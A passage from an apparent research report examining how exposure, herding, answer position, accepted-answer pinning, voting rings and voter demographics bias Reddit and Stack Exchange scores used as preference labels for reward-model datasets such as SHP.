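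Suppose 1,000 people read a sound but dull piece of legal advice. If 80% find it helpful and 2% of those upvote it, it gets 16 upvotes. If 30% of the same readers enjoy a joke and 10% of those upvote it, the joke gets 30. The joke's higher score accurately records how people voted, but the advice helped 800 people and the joke amused 300.

Voters may also have other reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that people upvote to express agreement or appreciation. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or joke, which is a fair reason to prefer a story but not medical advice. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, cites earlier research showing that upvotes reflect how people write their comments and which behaviours a community rewards.

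A comment's votes can also depend on the comments it competes with. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) reports that uneven competition between options, like uneven exposure, can change the preferences a model infers from people's choices. In a thread, a good answer directly below an excellent one may get few votes because readers have already found what they need.

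### Correcting for exposure

Search engines face the same problem because users click the top results partly because those are the ones they see. Joachims and colleagues correct for this with inverse-propensity weighting. They assume that a user clicks a result only after examining it and finding it relevant, and they divide each click by the chance that the user examined the result. A click on a result that one user in ten examines therefore counts as ten clicks. If *e* is the chance of examination and *r* is the chance that a user who examines the result finds it relevant, the weighted clicks average out to the right value:

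$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{click}}{e}\right] = \frac{e \cdot r}{e} = r$$

Dividing scores by relative exposure could recover the lost pair in the table. The earlier comment has 30 net upvotes, and the later one has 24 with only 0.4 times the exposure. The adjusted scores are 30 and 60, which correctly show that viewers approved of the later comment twice as much. But this method can't correct the score of a comment that nobody saw, and it gives great weight to a few votes on comments that hardly anyone saw. At a relative exposure of 0.01, a single stray upvote would count as 100.

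Treating a higher score as a preference also requires an estimate of exposure. Joachims and colleagues estimated it with a small experiment on a working search engine, moving results from different ranks to the top at random. Outside researchers can't rearrange Reddit's comments for its users, so they would have to infer exposure from existing data. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show why this can be impossible. They study models that predict clicks by adding a position score to a relevance score. If each result appears in only one position, raising its position score and lowering its relevance score by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. To separate the two, researchers need the same result, or very similar results, to appear in different positions. A final Reddit score has the same ambiguity, because doubling the exposure and halving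 the net approval rate leaves the expected score unchanged.

Records of when each vote arrived provide more information, since an answer's position and score change over time. *Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) uses these records from Amazon reviews and more than 80 Stack Exchange forums. Its model gives more weight to votes that go against the visible majority. An answer that gets three upvotes and then three downvotes therefore receives a lower quality estimate than one that gets the downvotes first, although both end with a net score of zero.

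Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, correct for position and earlier votes together. Their model predicts whether a vote on a Stack Exchange answer will be positive:

$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma\left(Q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

*Q* is the answer's quality, *R* is the share of earlier votes that were positive, *L* is the answer's relative length, and *D* is its rank on the page. The model learns *Q* and the weights λ, ν and β from the voting history. Liu and colleagues then estimate how people would have voted if the answer's rank and earlier votes had not influenced them.

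A test of the method on 120 Stack Exchange communities used helpfulness ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o as the standard. The adjusted rankings agreed with these ratings more closely than net scores did in 81% of communities. Agreement was still weak. In the eight communities reported in detail, rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 for net scores and from 0.15 to 0.26 for adjusted rankings. GPT-4o's ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality.

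The model includes only the votes people cast, not the people who read an answer without voting. It can therefore correct the balance between upvotes and downvotes, but it can't restore the upvotes an answer missed because few people saw it. SHP and SHP-2 contain final scores but no voting histories, so applying the method to them would require collecting more data.

Wang, Yang and colleagues propose a method, ImplicitRM, that tries to account for people who stay silent. It estimates how likely a user is to approve of a response and how likely the user is to act. They tested it on elicited labels after hiding some of the positive ones to simulate silence. On the HelpSteer dataset, ImplicitRM explained 31% of the variation in the true labels, while a model that treated silence as dislike explained 12%. Basic inverse-propensity weighting, which also treated silence as dislike, explained only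 6%, so a partial correction can be worse than none. On another dataset, ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest model was largest when only 10% of satisfied users acted. Forum voting may well be closer to that end of the range, but the researchers did not test ImplicitRM on real votes.

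## Randomised experiments on how people vote

Ordinary voting records can't show how strong herding is. A comment with a high score often gets more upvotes, but readers may be following the score or may agree that the comment is good. Researchers can separate these explanations by casting votes at random. Comments given a random upvote are on average no better than the rest, so if they end up with higher scores, the extra vote is the reason.

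### Random votes on a news site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They used an unnamed site where users submitted links, wrote comments and voted on both. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they followed 101,281 comments between December 2010 and May 2011. They gave 4,049 comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote as soon as they appeared, and left the other 95,290 alone. Users then cast 308,515 votes, about three per comment.

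A random upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. This is a relative increase, so if 5% of viewers would normally upvote, 6.6% would do so after the extra vote. The effect accumulated, and the upvoted comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. MIT News reported that they were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating.

Random downvotes had no comparable effect. They drew more downvotes from later users, but also more upvotes from users who apparently thought the downvote undeserved. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review article, the net effect was slightly positive but not statistically significant.

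Muchnik and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the site's users' general tendency to upvote. Both kinds of random vote led more people to vote and changed some people's opinions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a comment would normally get 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes, for a net score of 60, and any random vote raises the turnout from 100 to 120. If a random downvote also lowers the share of upvotes to 75%, the comment gets 90 upvotes and 30 downvotes, and its net score is still 60. If a random upvote raises the share to 82%, the comment gets about 98 upvotes and 22 downvotes, for a net score of 76.

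Extra turnout affects preference data in the same way as extra exposure, because the comment collects more votes from people who like it no more than before. A change of opinion alters the approval rate itself, so correcting for exposure won't undo it. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor's blog post about the experiment, says the team found little evidence that random votes attracted a different type of voter. The team did find that the votes changed how often particular groups of users upvoted, so changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

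Herding also depended on the topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. The experiment doesn't explain why. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked in MIT News whether the subjectivity or the emotional content of an issue makes the difference. If subjectivity does, herding should distort votes more in changemyview, where people argue about opinions, than in askphysics, and it should be weak on Stack Overflow. But the apparent absence of herding in some topics is weak evidence for this. The 4,049 upvoted comments average fewer than 600 per topic, and a typical comment gets three votes, so an effect within one topic can easily go unnoticed.

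### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger, in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, used the same method on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It cast the vote at once or after a delay of up to an hour, and recorded the post's score four days later. A second program did the same for the newest comment on the top post in Reddit's "rising" list. Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own votes from the scores before comparing the groups.

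| Items | Number | Mean score after a random upvote | Mean score after a random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | 101,281 | 25% higher | no significant change |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | no significant change | 37% lower |

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) had already reported the figures for posts. The two papers describe the same experiment, so the later one is not a replication.

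A few enormous scores skew the averages. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never got a vote. Yet a post given a random upvote was 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000. Comments did score higher after a random upvote in tests that compare the whole range of scores instead of the mean. The vote probably helped many ordinary comments slightly without producing more hits. The timing of the vote also mattered more for comments than for posts. An upvote that arrived an hour after the comment had no significant effect, whereas delaying the upvote hardly weakened its effect on posts.

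The two sites differ in ways that could explain why users corrected downvotes on one and not on the other. The unnamed site ordered comments by recency, so a downvote did not move a comment, and readers could still see it and upvote it. Reddit orders comments by votes and by default showed only the top 200, so a single early downvote could hide a new comment. Friendships between users, which are rare on Reddit, may also have played a part. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence, told MIT News that "friends" on the unnamed site tended to step in and correct negative votes.

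The Reddit results also combine herding with exposure, because a vote there changes both the score readers see and the post's position in the ordering. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for upvoted posts largely to visibility.

Their comment results need some caution. Equal chances should have put about 32,160 comments in each group, give or take a few hundred, but 35,704 got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and 28,952 got neither. Something other than chance affected the group sizes, perhaps comments dropping out before the final count, and it may have affected the scores too. The paper's introduction also gives the total as 128,316, which is the sum if the downvoted group is counted twice.

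For posts, Glenski and Weninger also tested subreddits separately. Among the top 500, 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes and 21.6% a significant effect of downvotes. AskReddit, where people ask one another open questions, showed both. It resembles SHP's communities more than the picture and video subreddits do, but SHP doesn't include it and takes its labels from comments, not posts.

### The same songs in eight separate markets

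These experiments measure how much one vote changes the average result, but not how differently the same items might fare if voting started again from zero. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

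Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who saw no counts, and a song's share of downloads varied between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The experiment ran twice. The first time, each participant saw the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who saw the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, much like a forum thread. Both the inequality and the unpredictability increased. Because the second design changed the order and also made the counts easier to notice, it can't show how much each change contributed to the increase.

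If two songs of middling quality formed a preference pair, the first could be labelled better in one world and the second in another. A Reddit thread runs only once, so nobody can check which of its labels would have been reversed in another run. Labels are more reliable when one reply is much better than the other.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran an experiment with 12,207 participants in which they made unpopular songs appear popular and popular songs appear unpopular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

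### Answer order and displayed scores

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used material much closer to that in the datasets: real questions and answers from Stack Exchange's forum for English learners. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose the most correct answer to each of ten questions, with either two or eight answers shown. One group of 270 workers saw the answers in random order without scores. Another 228 saw a score beside each answer, with the highest first, and were told it was the number of people who had chosen that answer before. The scores were random numbers, so neither score nor position was related to quality.

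When scores were shown, workers chose an answer from the top half of the list 58% of the time with two answers and 68% of the time with eight. If position had no effect, both figures would be 50%. Without scores, workers still favoured the top of an eight-answer list, but less strongly. With two answers and no scores, they chose the second more often, which Burghardt and colleagues could not explain.

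Among answers in the same position, those with higher scores did no better. This seems to contradict Muchnik and colleagues, whose random votes changed the displayed rating but not the order. But Burghardt and colleagues always put higher scores first, so they could not fully separate score from position. They mention early results from experiments in which score did not determine position, which also showed a minimal effect of scores. The tasks also differed, since the workers had to pick one answer, whereas users of a news site can ignore a comment. A visible score may have more effect on whether people vote than on which answer they choose.

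Workers agreed about the answers once the researchers averaged over position. An answer's popularity among workers who saw scores correlated with its popularity among those who didn't, at 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for eight. This supports using votes as preference data, because it suggests that people share preferences that votes could record under better conditions. To create such conditions, Burghardt and colleagues suggest showing new answers in random order at first and hiding their scores.

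Paid workers may not behave like Stack Exchange users, who choose their own questions. But on questions with two answers, the workers chose each position at close to the same rate as real voters did in 790,000 votes on the network's non-technical sites. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top answer more strongly than the workers did, so answer quality may have had more influence on the real votes.

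### Newer field experiments

More recent experiments have placed random votes on Stack Overflow itself, to study contributors rather than voters. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions in 2022. Their final sample contained 22,856 questions, each from a different user. Users who got an upvote were 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's question within four weeks. The upvote also made the question more visible and more likely to attract an answer, so early votes can affect how many answers a question gets and therefore how many preference pairs it supplies.

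Wachs and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jiang (2025), who gave random upvotes to Stack Overflow answers and found that their writers then answered 15% more. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave Reddit users in 12 subreddits awards instead of votes and tracked their later posts. These results don't show whether a random upvote on a Stack Exchange answer attracts further upvotes, which matters more for SHP-2 and WorldPM.

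### What herding does to a preference pair

SHP's timing rule removes some of the advantage that early comments get from more time on the page. It doesn't correct for stray votes in a comment's first few minutes, which a later comment can get as easily as an earlier one. Suppose two equally good comments would each finish with a score of 20. If the later one gets a stray early upvote and gains the 25% that Muchnik and colleagues measured, it finishes with 25, and SHP labels it as preferred. If the earlier one gets a stray early downvote and loses the 37% that Glenski and Weninger measured, it finishes with 12 or 13, and SHP again labels the later one as preferred. Requiring the winner to have at least twice the loser's score would remove both pairs. LitBench's rule, which requires a lead of at least 25% of the winner's score, would remove only the first.

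Outside an experiment, the first votes on a comment come from whoever reads a new thread first. If those readers upvote quick jokes or confident answers, herding can amplify their taste, and later votes will look like independent agreement. A score of several hundred may then partly reflect the opinion of the first few voters. This can skew scores towards what early readers like, whereas early votes cast at random would mostly add noise.

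Based on the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, Stanford cautions that SHP's labels might have been different if people had voted independently. It adds that models trained on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing a score. Someone reading a chatbot's answer also has no score to follow. Stanford says it is unclear whether herding changes a user's preference permanently or temporarily. If the change is permanent, the label at least describes what those users now like, but if it is temporary, the same users might choose the other comment when they reread both with the scores hidden.

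## Observed effects of timing, position and visibility

Most studies of voting on Reddit and Stack Exchange rely on the sites' ordinary records, which cover millions of votes but don't separate the possible causes of a high score. An early answer has more time to collect votes and often sits higher on the page. It may also be better, because people who know a subject well can answer quickly. Each study needs a way to separate these causes, and none does so completely.

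### Popularity and estimated quality

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, measured how closely a post's score follows its quality. He defined quality as the score a post would get if every post reached the same number of people and nobody saw earlier votes. To estimate it, he recorded the positions and votes of links on five large subreddits and on Hacker News, a technology news site, every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. His model predicts the number of votes in each interval:

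$$\text{expected votes} = \exp\big(q_i + p_j + \beta_1 \cdot \text{age} + \beta_2 \cdot \log(\text{score})\big)$$

Here *q_i* is the appeal of post *i* and *p_j* is the visibility of position *j*. Their effects multiply, so any post can expect twice as many votes in a position whose *p_j* is 0.69 higher. The model can separate appeal from position because posts move up and down the page. For Reddit, Stoddard also multiplied each post's appeal by the difference between its shares of upvotes and downvotes.

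He checked the method on the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues. The model used data from only the eight worlds with visible download counts to predict how often people downloaded each song when they saw no counts. The predictions were too low overall but were nearly proportional to the actual figures.

| Site or subreddit | Rank correlation between score and estimated quality |
|---|---|
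| Hacker News | 0.80 |
| todayilearned | 0.75 |
| videos | 0.63 |
| pics | 0.63 |
| news | 0.59 |
| worldnews | 0.54 |

If the two rankings are related as a normal distribution implies, a correlation of 0.54 means that the higher-scoring of two random posts is also the better one about 69% of the time. A correlation of 0.80 raises this to 80%. Mediocre posts seldom became the most popular, and good ones seldom got low scores.

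These figures probably overstate how closely votes track quality. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the scores, so a lucky run of votes can raise both the estimate and the score. He also had to leave out posts that disappeared too quickly to measure. Users submitted about 5,000 links to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached its main ranking. The study covers links rather than comments, and Stoddard excluded discussion subreddits, which are the most similar to those in SHP.

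Results from GuessTheKarma, a game in which players chose between two images without seeing scores or rankings, were less favourable. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) report in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* that the game covered 400 pairs and that Reddit scores were not very good predictors of the players' choices. Because the players made direct choices, as annotators do, the game comes closer than Stoddard's model to testing what a preference pair is supposed to record. But people may disagree more about images than about a cooking tip.

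Stoddard also compared Hacker News links that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Whether such a link started on the first page was mostly luck, because it depended on which other links were there at the time. Links that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Few readers go past the first page, so most links that started on later pages had little chance of a high score.

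### Good links that Reddit overlooked

In a 2013 study, Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, examined what happens when several people post the same link on Reddit. His students had complained that links they shared there failed but succeeded when someone else posted them later. Nieman Lab reported that 52% of the links in the study that became popular had been posted at least once before without becoming popular.

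The later post may have had more than luck in its favor, such as a better time of day, a more suitable subreddit or a wittier title. Gilbert found that most reposts had a new title that kept most of the words in the original title, so he thought any effect of titles was probably subtle. Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, told Nieman Lab that truly remarkable links have no trouble getting noticed. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, describes some support for this view from a model of resubmitted pictures, which suggested that the score of high-quality content depends largely on the content itself.

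Gilbert's study can't settle the matter because it includes only links that eventually succeeded, which leaves out good links that nobody reposted or that failed every time. Stoddard's figures for r/videos have the same limitation. They cover only videos that had over a million views on YouTube and eventually did well on the subreddit. Of these, 59% did well on their first submission, and the rest needed at least one repost.

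Gilbert studied only the subreddit r/pics. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, collected every Reddit post from August 2014 and found that about 52% finished with a score of 1 or less. This matches Gilbert's figure only by coincidence, because Olson counted all posts, good and bad, while Gilbert counted popular links that had failed earlier.

SHP's minimum scores exclude most overlooked comments, including good ones that readers missed. A link can succeed on its second or third submission, but people rarely repost a comment in the same thread.

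### The advantage of answering first

The first answer to a Stack Overflow question is the only one on the page until a second is posted. Any upvotes it gets in that time then keep it above the second answer, because the site sorts answers by score. On Reddit, too, Gao and colleagues found that earlier replies to the same comment tended to attract more upvotes and more replies.

Early answers may deserve part of this advantage. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research which found that early answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from users with higher reputations. A simple comparison of first and second answers would therefore mix the effects of expertise and timing.

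A change in how Stack Overflow orders answers helps isolate the effect of position. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that it listed them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues compared about 200,000 votes from before the change with 2.8 million from after it, in the same paper that reports their experiment with paid workers. They looked at pairs of tied answers on questions without an accepted answer, so neither a higher score nor an acceptance mark could explain any difference in votes.

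When two answers were tied, the older one was up to 30% more likely to get the next vote if it was always listed first than if the order was random. On questions with 15 visible answers, it got about 45% of the pair's votes when listed first and 35% under random order. The 35% averages its shares when listed first and second, so its share when listed second must have been about 25%. Moving up one place nearly doubled its chance of getting the next vote. That vote broke the tie and kept the answer on top, which made further votes more likely.

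Most questions have far fewer than 15 answers, and the effect was smaller for those questions. An earlier analysis of the same rule change, which apparently combined questions with different numbers of answers, found no significant effect of position.

When answers appeared in random order, the older answer did better if two or three answers were visible, but the newer one did better if there were many. The results for questions with many answers fit the reasoning behind SHP's timing rule, since a newer answer that has already caught up may well be the better liked. The results for questions with two or three answers don't fit it, perhaps because early answerers there tend to know more.

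Dev and colleagues tried to separate position from herding on the English, mathematics and computer use sites of Stack Exchange. They measured how an answer's early votes and position affected its later votes. Ordinary regression would be misleading because a good answer attracts both early and late votes. They therefore used only the differences in early votes and position that they could predict from when an answer appeared, a technique called instrumental variables.

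Compared with this method, ordinary regression understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The smaller effect of early votes agrees with the experiment on paid workers, in which displayed scores had little effect once position was held constant.

The method assumes that an answer's timing affects its later votes only through its early votes and position. This assumption fails if experts answer sooner and write better answers. Dev and colleagues adjusted for each answerer's reputation to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise.

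They also found that an author's badges, which Stack Exchange awards for achievements and displays beside each answer, affect votes. Gold badges had the largest effect, while the reputation score had little. A reward model is normally given only the text of an answer, so it can't learn that some of the votes were due to the badge. It may instead learn to reward the style in which experienced users write.

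### How voters choose as answers multiply

*The Myopia of Crowds* analyses 23 million votes on 250 Stack Exchange communities. It fits a model to predict which answer each voter would choose, using the features of every available answer just before the vote. The features are scaled from 0 to 1 so that their importance can be compared.

The two most important features for predicting an answer's votes were its position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers to that question. The author's reputation, the number of links and the answer's readability mattered little. As the number of answers rose from 2 to 20, the top two features became more important and votes became easier to predict.

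Careful voting could also produce both results. Earlier voters put the top answer there, so it may be the best one, and a longer answer may be more complete. Burghardt and colleagues argue against this explanation for the effect of length because the number of words, as opposed to word share, had a slightly negative effect. They suggest that a long answer benefits from taking up more of the screen than the other answers. They also consider that people who vote late, when there are many answers, may be less thorough than those who vote early. They acknowledge that their data can't fully separate such habits from answer quality.

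Whatever the cause, the pattern matters for reward models because questions with many answers supply the most pairs. Unless a dataset limits the number of pairs per question, much of it will come from the pages where voters rely most on position and length. Pairing answers to the same question doesn't remove the effect of length, since the answer with the larger word share is always the longer one. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to favor longer answers even if voters were responding only to how much of the screen an answer filled.

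### Accepted answers at the top of the page

Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although the answer itself had usually not changed. *The Myopia of Crowds* reports that this difference grew with the number of answers. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes a similar 2015 finding by Gantayat and colleagues that, once an asker had accepted an answer, the community voted for it over alternatives whose scores had been similar or higher.

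Accepting an answer both put a green checkmark beside it and moved it to the top of the page regardless of its score. Readers would have seen an accepted answer with 12 votes before another answer with 20.

In September 2021 Stack Overflow stopped pinning the accepted answer and began sorting answers strictly by score. Stack Exchange said in its announcement that users had requested this since 2013 and that research from its project on outdated answers supported the change. The announcement gives no figures for the effect on votes. Some commenters argued that the asker's problem was already solved and that later visitors needed the answer most people approved of. Others replied that the asker was the person most likely to have tried the solution.

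The other sites in the network kept the pin unless their users asked to remove it. Mathematics, Physics and Ask Ubuntu removed it, while Super User, Code Review and Puzzling kept it. Researchers could use this difference as a natural experiment. They could take accepted answers that were not the highest-scoring and compare how quickly they gained votes before and after September 2021, using the sites that kept the pin as a control. If these answers' share of new votes fell only on sites that removed the pin, position was probably responsible, because both groups kept the checkmark. The comparison would be imperfect because each site chose whether to keep the pin, and the sites may have differed in how much their users trusted accepted answers.

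For votes cast under the old rule, the label is more trustworthy when the accepted answer lost, because the other answer outscored it despite appearing lower on the page. When the accepted answer won, its lead may have come from being pinned, and SHP-2's timing rule doesn't correct for this if the accepted answer was also the later of the two.

### Coordinated votes

Some votes are attempts to gain reputation. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from the boards where users discuss how the sites work, and identified six kinds of manipulation. Users most often mentioned voting rings, in which a group of people upvote one another's posts. Other kinds included revenge downvoting and giving a bounty to a friend instead of to the best answer.

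Stack Overflow's public data don't show who cast each vote, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. One of their algorithms searches for isolated groups of users who keep answering one another's questions, especially if they reply very quickly or accept every answer. Another looks for sudden jumps in a user's reputation. Stack Overflow had already taken reputation away from about 60% to 80% of the users the algorithms flagged. This figure measures how often the algorithms agreed with the site's own enforcement, not how many users cheat or what share of votes is fraudulent. Stack Overflow doesn't share the information about fraud needed to estimate those.

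Even a small ring can reverse a label because most answers have few votes. If one answer has six honest upvotes and another has three, four friends can put the second ahead by 7 to 6. The timing rule doesn't prevent this if the ring's answer came later. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a complaint that a new user posted a close copy of an existing answer just before a bounty expired, and that the asker accepted it within minutes. Stack Overflow cancels fraudulent votes when it finds them, but the researchers report that it often penalised only one or two members of a suspicious group.

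### What pairing replies from the same thread corrects

Pairing replies from the same thread eliminates differences between communities and between questions as explanations for why one reply got more votes. Adding a rule about when the replies were posted eliminates one more explanation, but several remain.

| Reason for a higher score | Pairs from the same thread | Same thread, with SHP's timing rule |
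|---|---|---|
| Busier community or more popular question | removed | removed |
| More time to collect votes | remains | removed |
| Higher place on the page | remains | partly removed |
| Acceptance by the asker | remains | remains if the later answer was accepted |
| Larger share of the words | remains | remains |
| Author's badges | remains | remains |
| Coordinated votes | remains | remains |

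Gao and colleagues acknowledge that herding and unequal visibility may still affect the pairs they made with a one-hour window.

Position is probably the most serious of the remaining problems because, where answers are sorted by score, votes move an answer up and a higher position brings it more votes. The timing rule removes more of this effect when the earlier answer was far ahead. If the earlier answer has ten votes, the new one must collect more than ten from a lower position to overtake it, which is good evidence that readers prefer it. If both are near zero, a single vote can put the new answer on top, and its later votes may be due as much to its position as to its content.

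Final scores can't distinguish these cases, but Stack Exchange's public data include the order of votes and the day of each one. From these, researchers can reconstruct roughly where an answer stood when it received each vote, as Burghardt and colleagues did. Researchers could then keep only the pairs in which the later answer overtook the earlier one after trailing by a wide margin. Reddit publishes no such history, so researchers have to record scores repeatedly while a thread is active. Stoddard notes that this became harder after his study, when a change to Reddit's API increased the number of requests needed to collect the upvote percentages of 1,000 posts from one to 1,000.

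## Who casts the votes and whether communities share a taste

Neither Reddit nor Stack Overflow publishes who cast each vote. Surveys of the sites' users are the closest substitute, though most of the people they describe may rarely vote.

### Who uses the two sites

Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026 which social media platforms they ever use, and 25% named Reddit. The share varies much more by age and education than by gender:

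| Characteristic | Group with the highest share | Group with the lowest share |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40% | 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | college graduates: 36% | high school or less: 12% |
| Income | $100,000 or more: 36% | under $30,000: 16% |
| Type of area | suburban: 29% | rural: 16% |
| Party | Democrats and leaners: 32% | Republicans and leaners: 20% |
| Gender | men: 27% | women: 23% |

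In SHP's dataset card, Stanford warns that Reddit users are disproportionately male and mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, citing a 2013 Pew survey. Men make up only about 53% of Reddit's adult users in the United States in Pew's 2026 figures, so the warning about gender is now barely true there. Both surveys cover only Americans, so they can't confirm or update the claim about countries.

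But the newer figures don't describe the people who voted on SHP's comments. All of SHP's posts date from before 2023, and many are among the highest-scoring of all time. Pew found that 11% of American adults used Reddit in early 2019 and 18% in early 2021, so most of those votes came from a smaller share of the public.

Stack Overflow's users are a more specialised group. For its latest Developer Survey, Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Among those who described their employer, 27% worked alone or in a company with fewer than 20 employees, and 14% worked for one with at least 10,000. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) has more on respondents' backgrounds. Six countries (the United States, Germany, India, the United Kingdom, France and Canada) supplied half of the responses. About 11% of respondents were students. Some 53% had been coding for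 more than ten years and 25% for more than twenty, which is a rough guide to their age.

*A look at gender demographics in the developer community* reports that men made up 91% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey. The article is by the organiser of a separate survey of JavaScript programmers, in which 7% of 39,471 respondents that year identified as women, non-binary or gender-non-conforming.

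Stack Overflow acknowledges in the notes to *How do you feel about the length of the survey this year?* (2025) that it recruits respondents mostly through its own website, newsletters and blog, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. This makes the survey a poor guide to programmers in general, but it may be a better guide to the site's voters, who are probably frequent visitors too. The survey doesn't cover the rest of the Stack Exchange network, and SHP-2 and WorldPM also draw on sites about subjects other than programming.

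The two groups also overlap. In the 2025 survey, 54% of respondents said they used Reddit, although Stack Overflow recruited fewer than 2% of them through ads there. A dataset that combines votes from both sites therefore doesn't sample two separate groups of people.

### From readers to voters

Pew's survey counts anyone who has looked at Reddit even once as a user, but voting requires an account. Glenski and Weninger's experiment and the model of Digg both suggest that few of the people who see an item vote on it. The share of users who ever vote on anything must be higher than the share who vote on any one item.

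The sites also differ in whether voters are also writers. Anyone with a Reddit account can vote without ever writing a comment. Before Stack Overflow introduced free votes, voting required reputation, so nearly all votes came from people who also asked or answered questions. People who only used answers they found through a search engine could not vote.

Small differences in how often people vote can make the voters quite different from the users as a whole. If men made up 53% of Reddit's users but each voted twice as often as a woman did, they would cast 69% of the votes. A few people can also cast a large share of the votes. If one voter in twenty cast 20 votes a week and the rest cast one each, that small group would cast just over half of all votes. Someone who votes in every thread also affects far more preference pairs than someone who votes once a week.

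The mix of voters can also change over time. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents now visit the site less for simple questions, while 16% visit more often to check the sources behind AI answers. A growing share of new votes may therefore come from people who have difficult problems or are checking AI answers.

Unrepresentative voters can still produce the right label if other people would have preferred the same reply. For example, a professional chef and a beginner may agree on which of two comments better explains how to save a split sauce. Who votes matters where tastes differ, and comparing communities is one way to find those differences.

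### What different communities reward

Some differences are written into a community's rules. Kumar, Park and colleagues contrast two history subreddits in *ComPO* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to particular communities. AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with cited sources, while r/History gets similar questions but doesn't enforce such rules. Stanford says most comments in SHP don't cite sources and names AskHistorians as an exception.

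A reward model may struggle to learn from AskHistorians' votes that answers should cite sources. Moderators enforce this rule, so unsourced answers are less likely to stay up long enough to collect votes. If both comments in a pair cite sources, the model can't learn from that pair that citing sources is better than not citing them. The votes show which of the allowed answers readers preferred, and they might have preferred a clearer explanation or a better story.

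On changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A good reply is persuasive, and the poster can award a "delta" to one that changed their mind. SHP ignores deltas and uses votes, which come from onlookers who may have agreed with the reply from the start. On Stack Overflow, an answer is usually meant to make some code work, and voters can check it by running the code. A reward model trained on all three communities has to learn a single score for scholarship, persuasion and practical usefulness.

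*PrefPalette*, the 2025 project that sampled equally from about 680 subreddits, examined which qualities predict votes in each community. Scholarly communities favoured longer and more stimulating comments, communities built around conflict favoured sarcasm and directness, and support communities favoured empathy. A sarcastic reply could therefore score well in one subreddit and poorly in another, even if voters in both understood it the same way.

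### Whether preferences carry over between subreddits

Stanford trained a single model, a version of Google's FLAN-T5, on all 18 subreddits in SHP. It chose the higher-scoring comment in 72–73% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit will predict poorly on an unrelated one, for example if it is trained on askculinary and tested on askcarguys.

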